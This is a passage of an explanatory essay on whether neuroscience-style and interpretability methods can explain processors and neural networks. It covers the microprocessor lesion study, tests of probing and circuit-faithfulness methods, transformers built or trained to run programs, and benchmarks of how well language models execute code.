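Damage to the Donkey Kong cartridge can't affect Space Invaders, so every effect would be limited to one game. The effects would also be much more specific than those of lesions to the chip. If flipping one bit makes the barrels roll the wrong way and changes nothing else, that bit almost certainly belongs to the rule for barrels.

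The original test would miss most of this because it checked only whether the first frame appeared. A game with a discoloured ape still draws a frame, and the rules for barrels don't run during start-up. The experimenters would have to play each damaged game, or have software play it, and compare the result with the intact version.

Lesioning the program's bytes would cause some of the same problems as lesioning transistors. Instructions on the 6502 are one to three bytes long, so a flip that changes an instruction's length can make the chip decode the following bytes incorrectly and crash. Researchers would learn as little about the damaged byte from a crash as they learn about a transistor when damaging it stops the chip. Damage to a routine that draws every figure would ruin the whole picture, much as damage to the clock stops every game. Even a complete list of what each byte affects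 would not explain how the game's rules work together. To understand that, a programmer would need the chip's instruction set to translate the bytes back into instructions and read them. For explaining a game, lesioning the program is more suitable than lesioning the chip that interprets it, but much less useful than reading the program.

### Is a brain like a processor?

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some of the audience at an early presentation of the study said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

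One complaint is that the range of behaviour was too narrow. Jonas and Kording agree that three games starting up, with no player, exercise only part of what the chip can do, and that this limited the matrix factorisation in particular. A wider range would also have changed the lesion counts. Each extra game could only shrink the group of transistors that no game needs and the group that every game needs, and some of the 186 would turn out to matter for other games. That would correct the mistake about Donkey Kong transistors without explaining what any of them do. Jonas and Kording instead suggest a narrower task that makes the chip repeat a single operation, such as one calculation, so that the effect of a lesion is easier to interpret.

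Jonas and Kording acknowledge other weaknesses. They used classic methods, and newer ones might do better. Treating the on-off states of transistors as "firings" was artificial. Brains also have far more varied components, work in parallel on a much larger scale and evolved, so they advise caution in generalising from the chip to the brain. But they argue that the chip should have been the easier case because it is smaller, more orderly and open to any experiment, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

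Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute thinks there is such a reason. He told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A processor's software is separate from its hardware, so the same machine can run any number of programs. But in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections themselves from minute to minute. If so, damage to part of a brain can remove a particular ability because that part holds the ability. Sejnowski added that brains are highly redundant, and some circuits can take over when others fail.

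The point about redundancy counts against lesion studies. If another circuit takes over, removing a part may have no effect even if that part normally does the work. Jonas and Kording make this point themselves. The point about software is more serious, and a SelfAwarePatterns blog post with almost the same title as the original paper, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, develops it. Brain damage in a particular region very often causes a particular deficit, whereas nearly nine in ten of the chip's transistors stopped either every game or none. The post's explanation is that neurons are roughly a million times slower than transistors, so a brain would be too slow if it ran layers of software and has to build most of its abilities into the hardware. The post also argues that the lesion study mixed two levels. A fair test of a general-purpose machine would be to find which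 lesions prevent it from adding, comparing or storing numbers, since running Donkey Kong belongs to a level above those operations.

According to the post, Jonas answers that nobody can rule out a large software layer in the brain. This is correct but weak, since the pattern of deficits is evidence against such a layer, at least for abilities like vision. The suggested fairer test is a good idea and fits what Jonas and Kording say about isolating single operations. It would help explain the interpreter but not the game, for the reasons already given.

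### Where trained networks fall

A trained network does not fit neatly on either side of Sejnowski's contrast. Training changes its weights roughly as learning changes the connections in a brain, and no engineer designs separate hardware and software levels for it. A network that only labels photographs has no program in its input, so its software and hardware are the same thing.

A language model is more like the 6502 than a brain in that its weights are fixed and its task comes from the prompt. But its weights also supply words such as "maison", which makes it like a brain too. We therefore have to draw the line between interpreter and program separately for each behaviour, and we can't determine where it falls from evidence about a chip.

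*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that language models are more like brains than computers. Engineers design each level of a computer so that people working on the next level can ignore its internals, so a transistor's activity has almost nothing to do with what is on the screen. Training doesn't separate a network into levels like this. It gradually adjusts the whole network in whatever direction improves the final output, and the essay suggests that this ties internal parts to things in the world. Interpretability researchers find many units in networks with recognisable meanings, and can change a model's behaviour predictably by strengthening or weakening them. Researchers who applied similar methods to the 6502 found almost no parts like this.

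The difference is a good reason not to assume that interpretability research will fail as the chip study did, but it does not show that the weights hold the whole explanation. A unit that is active when a model translates into French could be part of a stored ability, part of the state of a task that the prompt has set up, or both. The essay itself acknowledges that researchers can find and steer such variables in brains and language models but cannot yet give a full mechanical account of either.

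### The same test for interpretability methods

Many methods for studying networks are similar to the ones that failed on the chip. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) equates the lesions of neuroscience with ablations, in which a researcher replaces some of a network's activations with zeros, averages or values from another input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that linear probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a property from a network's activations, are essentially the same as an established technique for analysing brain scans. These similarities raise the question of how well the methods perform on networks whose workings are already known.

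Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks because researchers can observe and manipulate every part of a network. She and David Bau made the case again in a later paper, *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. Trained networks offer complete data, as the 6502 did, but unlike the 6502 they have no textbook account to compare the results with.

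One way to avoid this problem is to study an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The paper gathers similar results from neural networks, where attribution maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative.

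The same methods may still find something real in trained networks. However, a random network also passes on information about the words in its input, so a probe can find that information even though the network has not learned to use it. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and trusting only results that exceed that baseline. The chip study had no such control. A chip with scrambled wiring might also have shown rhythms and tuned transistors, in which case researchers could have recognised these findings as uninformative without knowing the chip's design.

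A more fundamental problem raised in the paper is that a network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Ablating one then changes little, and researchers can find incompatible explanations that all fit the data. In this respect, networks are harder to interpret than the 6502, which often stopped working when it lost a single transistor.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how researchers choose between explanations of a network. These explanations are often circuits, sets of components and connections thought to do a particular task. Researchers score a circuit's "faithfulness" by keeping it running, replacing the signals from the rest of the network, and measuring how close the output stays to the original. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on fourteen tasks, ten in small networks built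 around a known computation and four in ordinary pretrained language models. They counted how often the score favoured the circuit that was worse at reproducing the intact network's answers on new prompts.

How often the worse circuit scored higher depended heavily on what replaced the missing signals. On a task that involves comparing years, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. On one task with a known mechanism, again with zeros, an altered circuit scored higher than the true one in 71.7 per cent of pairs, even though in those pairs it matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The error also affects circuits that researchers would find in practice. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods on the pretrained models, the worse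 circuit scored higher in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues propose that replacing the surrounding signals gives the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive, so the score partly reflects how well a circuit copes with strange inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 of the wrong choices reversed. Their own standard is imperfect because it also replaces signals, using values from other prompts. But by this standard the known mechanisms matched the intact networks' answers at least 97 per cent of the time, so correct explanations do score well on it. The lesions on the 6502 had a related problem. Forcing a transistor on changes the inputs of every part that depends on it, and a game may fail because of what those parts then do.

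The most direct successor to the chip study is *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026), which uses the same console. Maier and colleagues built two emulators, programs that imitate the whole machine, and matched a reference emulator exactly on 64 games, in both memory contents and pixels. They wanted to make the machine suitable for gradient methods, which explain a network's output by calculating how much it would change if each input or weight changed slightly. Ordinary computers don't allow this, because a bit cannot change slightly. The emulators compute every step exactly as the original does, but pair it with a smooth approximation used only to calculate gradients.

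The cartridge's memory serves as the weights. To read the byte at address a, the emulator multiplies that byte by one and every other byte in memory by zero, then adds up the results. This gives the same answer as an ordinary read, but the gradient now identifies the byte that supplied it. Researchers can therefore investigate which bytes of the program are responsible for a pixel, which was not possible with the methods in the chip study. The setup follows Olah's comparison, in which the program corresponds to the weights and the processor to the fixed architecture.

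A first trial with Space Invaders shows how a method can go wrong even here. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon, but the standard gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, which would imply that the joystick does nothing. It was zero because the cannon's position is a whole number, which the gradient cannot pass through. When Maier and colleagues used a smoothed version of the position, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon and gave the correct direction of movement. They could recognise the zero as an error only because they knew how the machine worked.

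Maier and colleagues have not yet compared explanation methods on the console or studied a trained network playing its games. Because one emulator runs all 64 cartridges, researchers could also use it to test whether a method, given several games, attributes what the games share to the machine and what differs between them to the cartridges. Neither the original study nor the work on circuits provides such a test.

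## Transformers constructed to run any program

The argument's first premise is that a network's weights can implement a general-purpose interpreter. Engineers designed the 6502 processor to run any program, and several researchers have since designed transformers to do the same, calculating the weights instead of training them. Because these researchers know what each weight is for, there is a textbook account of how their networks work, which trained networks lack.

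### Why one forward pass is not enough

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, so a network with seven layers can do at most seven rounds of computation before it produces an output. A longer input gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it does not add rounds. For inputs of a given length, a forward pass is therefore a fixed circuit without feedback loops.

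Programs have no fixed limit on how many steps they run. A loop that repeats a calculation until some number reaches zero may run twice or a billion times, and some programs never stop. A transformer's forward pass always stops, so no choice of weights can make a single pass behave like a universal machine.

The limit also affects programs that do stop. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, a paper about building arithmetic circuits into existing language models, Sah (2026) notes that a single pass with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Shortcuts sometimes let a shallow network compute the result of many steps in a few layers, but complexity theorists do not expect such shortcuts to exist for every program, because several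 classes of problems that they believe to be different would then be the same.

The remedy is to run the network repeatedly and let each pass use the results of the last. Parity, for example, is the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. For the string 1011, a network could write a running answer after each digit (1 for odd, 0 for even): 1, 1, 0, 1. Each pass needs only the previous answer and the next digit, however long the string is. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Hahn that transformers cannot compute parity without such written steps, although the proof covers only certain idealised kinds of attention.

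Transformers built to run any program have used two kinds of repetition. A looped transformer feeds the last layer's output vectors back into the first layer, so each pass overwrites the state. With an ordinary language model, software appends each new token to the context, so the state has to be recoverable from a record that only grows. In both designs, the interpreter consists of the weights and a simple outer loop.

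### Early constructions

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a looped transformer that simulates a computer with only one instruction. The instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"), takes three addresses, a, b and c. The machine subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the machine goes to line c of the program. Otherwise it goes to the next line.

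With enough memory, this single instruction is sufficient for any computation. For example, two subtractions can add 3 and 5, starting with 3 in cell X, 5 in cell Y and 0 in cell Z.

| Line | Instruction | Effect | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SUBLEQ X, Z, 2 | Z becomes 0 − 3 = −3 | 2, by the jump |
| 2 | SUBLEQ Z, Y, 3 | Y becomes 5 − (−3) = 8 | 3, without a jump |

The input to the transformer is a table of numbers with three regions: the program's instructions, the memory, and a scratchpad for work in progress. Giannou and colleagues compare it to a punchcard. Each column has its own address, written as a sequence of +1s and −1s, and the scratchpad holds the address of the current instruction.

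Each pass through the network's nine layers executes one instruction. Attention compares the current address with the addresses of all the columns and copies the matching instruction into the scratchpad. Two attention heads, which are separate comparisons within a layer, then fetch the two numbers to be subtracted. The next layers subtract them in binary, another writes the result back to memory, and the remaining layers determine the next instruction. Attention always mixes in a little of the columns that don't match, so a final step rounds the numbers back to exact values before the next pass.

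A longer program takes more passes through the network but no more layers. A bigger memory requires slightly wider vectors because its addresses have more digits, so the construction is strictly a family of networks of different sizes. Similar networks with up to 13 layers can also run programs whose individual steps are more powerful, such as multiplying matrices.

This machine keeps its instructions apart from its memory, so a program cannot change itself. In 1946, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann wanted programs to have that ability. *ALTA* (2024) presents a SUBLEQ interpreter that allows it and needs only three layers per instruction.

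Qiu and colleagues studied a setup closer to how people use language models, with one model and a different prompt for each task. They proved that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt for that function, and that the same prompt works for inputs of any length. Earlier proofs had shown only that each computable function has some transformer that computes it, so the weights could differ for each function.

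The prompts are programs in a small language that Qiu and colleagues designed. Its programs use two tapes of zeros and ones, with a marker on one cell of each. An instruction can move a marker left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line depending on the marked cell, or stop. The transformer writes down each step as it runs the program and uses this record to work out what the tapes contain. If a Turing machine takes t steps for a calculation, the transformer takes on the order of t log t.

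Qiu and colleagues also explain that the network cannot simply have memorised the functions, because it is finite and there are infinitely many computable functions. This is close to the argument's third premise, that a description of an interpreter does not determine which program it runs. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic and an unlimited context, so no real model fully meets its conditions.

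Constructed weights can also contain a program instead of an interpreter. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, proved that transformers that write out their steps can run textbook algorithms almost as efficiently as an ordinary computer. Each algorithm gets its own weights, with the lines of the algorithm built into the layers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes with software that similarly turns each Turing machine into its own transformer. A researcher who fully understood such weights would know the program. Weights compiled from a sorting machine can only sort, but compiling a universal machine, which is itself a Turing machine, produces an interpreter.

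*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a looped transformer whose weights hold both a fixed interpreter and an encoded program. The network copies the program into its context and then executes it. Its behaviour therefore depends on a program in the context, but a complete reading of the weights would still reveal that program.

### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

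These early machines are awkward to program. In March 2026, researchers at the company Percepta presented a transformer that runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and other languages compile to. WebAssembly keeps its working numbers on a stack, like the five-instruction machine described earlier, but it also has conditional jumps and memory that programs can read and write.

The network described in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) is small. It has seven layers with 18 attention heads each, and it represents each token as a vector of 36 numbers, so each head's queries and keys are only two numbers long. Based on the code in the post, the seven layers contain 63,504 weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

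The program enters the context as tokens. The model then appends a trace, a record of what the machine does at each step. The model has no memory it can overwrite, so it must reconstruct the current state by looking back through the program and the trace.

Tzamos gives a program that adds 3 and 5. Each number takes four bytes, with the least significant byte first, so 3 appears as 03 00 00 00. After each number in the trace, the model writes a token that records how the stack's height has changed.

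| Program line | What the model writes | Change in height | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| i32.const 03 00 00 00 | 03 00 00 00 | +1 | 3 |
| i32.const 05 00 00 00 | 05 00 00 00 | +1 | 3, 5 |
| i32.add | 08 00 00 00 | −1 | 8 |
| output | out(08) | not recorded | not recorded |

The model then writes a token for "halt". To carry out the addition in the third line, it has to determine which line comes next, how high the stack is and which two numbers are on top.

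The model uses running sums to track the height of the stack and its place in the program. If an attention head gives every earlier token the same score, its output is the average of their values. Multiplying by the number of tokens turns the average into a sum. For example, if three tokens carry the values +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3 and the sum is 1, which is the height of the stack after the program performs the addition.

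To fetch a number from the stack or from memory, the model needs to find the token that stored a value at a particular index. A token that stores something at index j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a later token that needs the value at index i produces the query (i, 1). Their matching score is:

score = i × 2j + 1 × (−j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The last form shows that the score is highest when j equals i and falls as j moves away in either direction, which is why the lookup works. For i = 3, the scores are as follows.

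| Index j | Key | Score for the query (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 |

The head picks the token with the highest score and returns its value. (A copy of the post prints the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign, which would fail because the scores would be 0, 7, 16, 27, 40 and 55, and the largest index would always win.) This method needs at least two numbers per key, because with only one, every positive query would pick the largest key and every negative query the smallest.

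The model must also find the latest value at an index. In the example, the bottom position of the stack first holds 3 and later holds 8. Both tokens have the same key, so a head that averages ties would return 5.5. An engineer can fix this by adding a tiny amount, larger for each new token, to the second number of the key. The latest token at an index then scores highest, as long as the additions stay too small to outweigh the difference of 1 between neighbouring indices.

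That difference also sets a practical limit. At index 1,000,000, the correct score is a trillion and the neighbouring scores are only 1 lower, so the hardware must store about 12 digits to tell them apart. Qiu and colleagues face a similar problem, and in their proof the number of digits needed grows slowly with the length of the run.

Two-number keys also make the model fast. An ordinary transformer compares each query with every earlier key, so each new token takes more computation than the last. Keys with two numbers are points on a plane, and the highest-scoring point always lies on the outer boundary of the set. Software can search that boundary in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so after a million tokens it needs roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and runs of millions of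 steps.

The demonstration program is a Sudoku solver compiled from ordinary code. It solved every puzzle in the benchmarks Percepta used, and it solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. Tzamos also gives a general guarantee that if the solver is correct, the transformer will execute it correctly.

### Were the weights compiled or trained?

The post is ambiguous about where the weights came from. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", which suggests training, but in the next sentence he mentions the "compilation machinery" that the team built to generate the weights.

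The other evidence points clearly to compilation. On its code page, Percepta describes the software as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights. Sah lists the weights as the product of mixed-integer linear programming, a method for finding numbers that meet exact conditions. The guarantee about correct solvers also makes sense if the weights were calculated, since training ordinarily provides no assurance about programs outside the tests.

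Percepta's network is therefore evidence for the argument's first premise but not for its second.

### Loom

*Loom* (Turkcan, April 2026) presents another constructed machine, which returns to the looped design of Giannou and colleagues. The machine has eight layers and 22 instructions, and it executes one instruction per forward pass. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions.

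The machine's entire state is a fixed-size table of numbers. In the standard version, the table has 155 rows and 1,024 columns. Thirty-two columns serve as a scratchpad, 64 hold data and 928 hold the program. Each pass reads the table and produces an updated one, so a pass takes the same amount of computation after a million steps as at the start.

Turkcan turns every operation into a subtraction, which lets 22 instructions fit into fewer layers than Giannou and colleagues used for one instruction. To add two numbers, the network reverses the sign of one and subtracts it from the other. To copy a number, it subtracts zero. An earlier layer prepares the pair of numbers, and a single layer can then do the arithmetic for all the instructions.

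The same Loom design runs a sorting program, a playable Snake game of 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver of 284. Turkcan's project page also includes Conway's Game of Life, in 570 instructions. Loom's results matched those of an ordinary interpreter for the same instruction set on every program Turkcan tested.

Loom and Percepta's network both have weights that are independent of the program, so Turkcan's use of this property to contrast them is misleading. They differ in where they store their program and state.

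| | Percepta | Loom |
|---|---|---|
| Program | tokens at the start of the context | columns of the state table |
| State | spread over a growing trace | the rest of the table |
| Record of earlier steps | complete | overwritten |

In Percepta's network, the context holds both the program and the full history of the run. A single snapshot of Loom's table contains the full program, every number in memory and the current line, but not the earlier steps of the run. A researcher who wants that history has to save the table after each pass.

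### What a complete reading of these weights would reveal

If a researcher received the weights of Percepta's network, without a program or any documentation, and worked out what all of them do, that would be a complete success for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher could write a manual for the network, but the manual wouldn't answer the same questions about a program the network runs.

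| What the weights reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| which instructions exist and what each one does | which instructions the program contains, and in what order |
| how attention finds the latest value at an index | which values the program stores |
| how running sums track the height of the stack | how high the stack will get |
| how a jump changes the current line | how often the program jumps, and whether it ever stops |

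The manual would not show whether the machine is solving a Sudoku or adding 3 and 5, because the machine uses the same 63,504 numbers for both.

In the version of Loom that runs the Sudoku solver, each instruction is three 9-bit addresses, so the program's 284 instructions take up 7,668 bits. By the counting argument given earlier, knowing the weights could shorten the description of fewer than one in a million programs of that length by more than 20 bits. The Sudoku solver could in principle be an exception, but Turkcan derived the weights from the instruction set, not from any particular program.

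An engineer can still use the weights to draw conclusions about all programs at once. The standard version of Loom stores each number in eight bits, including the sign, so an engineer can prove that no program will store a number above 127. The weights can also help locate an error. If Percepta's machine fills in a Sudoku incorrectly and its weights match the design, the mistake must be in the solver or the supplied puzzle. The drawback of Tzamos's guarantee is that the machine also executes faulty programs faithfully.

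A researcher who has the manual can easily read the program. In Percepta's case, the program is a list of instructions at the start of the context, and the manual defines each one. The researcher would not need to search the activations for a representation of the task.

This clean separation makes the constructed machines the best case for the argument, but also an unusual one. The weights of Percepta's network encode only how to execute instructions. Unlike a language model's weights, they don't store words such as "maison". Sah therefore classes the network as a dedicated machine, not a general language model. Its builders also chose this separation, and could have put the program in the weights instead. Tzamos proposes doing so as a next step. If a Sudoku solver were compiled into the weights, anyone who could read them would find the solver there.

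### From construction to training

These machines establish the first premise, that weights can be a general-purpose interpreter, at least within the limits of memory and precision that apply to any real computer. Even a small network is big enough. They do not show that training would produce such weights. Giannou and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-3 might use similar routines internally, but they warn that their method of designing weights has nothing in common with how developers train language models.

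Loom's standard version has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9 per cent are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. Turkcan calculated each weight from the job it had to do. Training starts from random numbers and makes many small changes that each slightly improve the network's predictions, and may never arrive at such a precise arrangement.

The training data may not favour an interpreter either. If the data contain only a few programs, a network could predict the data perfectly by storing those programs in its weights. An interpreter has an advantage only when the programs vary so much that storing them all is harder than learning the rules for executing any of them.

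Small errors are another obstacle. If errors are independent, a network that executes each instruction correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 instructions without a mistake. Turkcan and Giannou and colleagues both included steps that round the numbers back to exact values. A trained network without a similar correction might interpret short programs reliably but not long ones.

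The constructions also don't show what a trained interpreter would look like. Training might find a different way to look up values, so the absence of keys of the form (2j, −j²) in a language model would not be evidence that it has no interpreter. Testing the second premise requires experiments on trained networks. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which a transformer trained on randomly generated programs learned to run programs that people had written.

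## Networks that learn to run programs from their context

### A transformer trained as an interpreter

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with 59.5 million weights to run MicroPy, a small programming language they designed. MicroPy has conditionals, procedures that can call themselves, and objects whose attributes a program can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so programs have to add numbers bit by bit. Given enough memory, MicroPy programs can carry out any computation.

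The context holds the program's definitions, the current values of its variables and attributes, and any unfinished calls. The network uses this to write the next step of the run, which is either a retrieval or a rewrite. A retrieval looks something up in the context, such as the definition of a procedure or the latest value of a variable. A rewrite replaces an expression with a simpler one. For example, IF(a, b, c) becomes b if a is true and c otherwise.

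One of the test programs defines NOT(p) as IF(p, false, true). Without some of the bookkeeping, a run of NOT(NOT(true)) goes as follows.

| Step | What the network does | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | NOT(NOT(true)) |
| 1 | retrieves the definition of NOT | NOT(IF(p, false, true)), with p = true |
| 2 | retrieves p | NOT(IF(true, false, true)) |
| 3 | rewrites IF | NOT(false) |
| 4 | retrieves the definition of NOT | IF(p, false, true), with p = false |
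| 5 | retrieves p | IF(false, false, true) |
| 6 | rewrites IF | true |

A full record of a long run would overflow the network's context, which holds 4,096 tokens. Separate software called PENCIL prevents this by deleting the intermediate steps and keeping the result whenever the network finishes part of a calculation. After step 3, for example, only "false" remains of the inner call. The length of the context therefore depends on how much memory the program needs at one time, not on how long it runs.

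Xu and colleagues generated the training data automatically. One generator wrote random, meaningless programs and ran them for at most 128 steps. Another chose an arrangement of unfinished calls and wrote a program that would reach it, so that the training data also included rare situations. Each training example was a single correct step.

The test consisted of 252 runs of programs that people had written for six tasks: copying bits, flipping bits, adding, multiplying, checking solutions to small logic puzzles, and solving those puzzles. The network got every token right in all 224,708 steps. The longest run, a multiplication, took 7,552 steps, or 59 times the limit in training. The scoring treated each step separately, but the network always writes the most probable token, so if every step is right, it would produce the same run when working from its own output.

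This is direct evidence for the second premise because it shows that training can produce an interpreter. The network had not been trained on the test programs, so it had to get them from the context. The small errors that could have ruined long runs did not appear. The same weights copied bits or solved puzzles, depending on the program in the context.

It does not show that ordinary training produces interpreters, because every training example demonstrated one correct step of an interpreter, which is very different from predicting text from the internet. Strictly, the interpreter is the network and PENCIL together. PENCIL doesn't determine what the program does next, but it kept the network's input below 2,200 tokens in every test, well within the range of the training data. The programs' inputs were also small, with numbers of at most ten bits and puzzles of at most four variables, and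 all the results come from a single training run.

Versions of the network trained on narrower data made mistakes on cases outside that data. In one test, the network had to copy a list of 52 pending changes, longer than any list it had written in training. It put the wrong object in the eighteenth entry and copied the rest correctly. In another, the program used procedures that take no arguments, which were absent from the training data, and the network wrote seven wrong tokens in a run of 3,544 steps. A conventional interpreter copies a list of any length by the same rule, whereas the network seems to have learned rules that hold over the range of cases it was trained on. Xu and colleagues could cover the right range because they had designed the language and knew which cases would come up.

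Researchers had tried to train interpreters before. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2016), Reed and de Freitas trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, to control a memory of learned programs through purpose-built interfaces. As Xu and colleagues point out, the network could run only specific functions its designers had chosen. *The Imitation Game* (2025) also proposes teaching execution through training, with language models learning to write out their reasoning as a Turing machine would, unrolling every loop into a sequence of simple steps.

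### A language model as a universal machine

Most language models have no such specialised training. But *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, can act as a universal machine with a suitable prompt.

They used an old model of computation called a Lag system, which consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, appends the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the rule for "ab" is to write "c", the string "abd" becomes "bdc". This resembles the way a language model reads some text and appends a token.

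Schuurmans and colleagues translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each of which looks at two symbols. They put all the rules in Gemini's system prompt. Surrounding software then gives the model the next two symbols from a string, appends the model's answer to the end of the string, and moves forward one symbol. They tested all 2,027 cases with the model's randomness turned off, and it gave the correct output every time. No other case can arise, so the model and the software together can run any program if the string can grow without limit.

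The run has three levels. Gemini follows rules in its prompt, those rules define a universal machine, and that machine reads a program from the string.

But the result is weak evidence about what language models do in ordinary use. Each call to the model looks up an entry in a table that the prompt supplies, and the string outside the model serves as the memory. The method is also extremely slow. Moving the simulated Turing machine one square to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls, by the formula in the proof.

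Very simple systems can also be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, a table that gives the probability of the next token after any three tokens, can simulate any Turing machine in the same setup. Lewandowski and colleagues later found that even untrained networks can be universal. Proving that a language model is universal therefore does not show that it has learned anything like an interpreter. To find out whether it has, researchers have to give it a program, ask it to follow the steps, and measure what happens.

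### How reliably language models execute programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs, without letting them run any code. In each case, the model had to predict the program's output for two inputs, one leading to a short run and the other to a longer one. In one program, a loop repeats 5 times for the first input and 1,002 times for the second. The model also had to give the values of several variables at two points in the longer run, one in the middle of a loop and one just after that loop ended.

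The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, with missing answers counted as wrong. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate work before it answers.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
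| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Language models are much better at running programs when they reason in text, as the limits of a single forward pass would suggest. So to the extent that a language model is an interpreter, the interpreter is usually the model together with the text it writes.

In the table, every model with reasoning was better at predicting a program's final output than at giving the variables' values just after the loop. This does not look like step-by-step execution, because an interpreter has to finish the loop before it can print the final output. Perhaps the models sometimes recognise what a program computes and get the answer by a shortcut. But the questions about variables also asked for several values in a set format and used slightly altered programs, and Chen and colleagues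 warn that the gaps do not isolate how models keep track of a program's state.

All the models did very poorly on some programs. On 30 inputs to a routine from NetworkX, a widely used software library for analysing networks, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others got none right.

Turing machines and similar systems make a purer test, because running them takes almost no knowledge of programming. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses tag systems, which are close relatives of Lag systems. In its version, each step appends the word that the rules assign to the first symbol, then deletes the first two symbols. If the rule for B is to append D, BAEEC becomes EECD. Some tag systems of this kind are universal, so a model that could execute all of them without error would be a universal machine.

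Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Wu and colleagues tested, made no mistakes in 94 of 100 systems over at most 30 steps. In ten longer runs, its first error came between step 16 and step 683. It performed about equally well with Latin letters, digits, Greek letters and characters such as @ and #, which suggests that it was following the rules and not relying on familiar sequences. The test dates from 2025, and newer models may run for many more steps before making an error.

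Unlike a processor, a language model can become less accurate as it executes more steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a task, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy on each step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more errors once their context contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

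The difficulty of individual steps matters too. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long tasks cluster on a few hard steps, and *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) names operations such as multiplying large numbers as the main obstacle to simulating code. The calculation in the previous section assumed independent errors at a constant rate, so it is only a rough guide to how long a trained interpreter will run correctly.

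Training on execution helps, as it did with MicroPy. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with Meta's Code World Model in which developers added records of running Python programs to the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. Its score for predicting the output of short functions rose from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, but its score for fixing bugs in real software barely changed, from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent. Ordinary training on code had evidently left much of the skill of execution unlearned. Together, these results weaken the expectation that developers who train models to be useful programmers will get reliable interpreters as a by-product.

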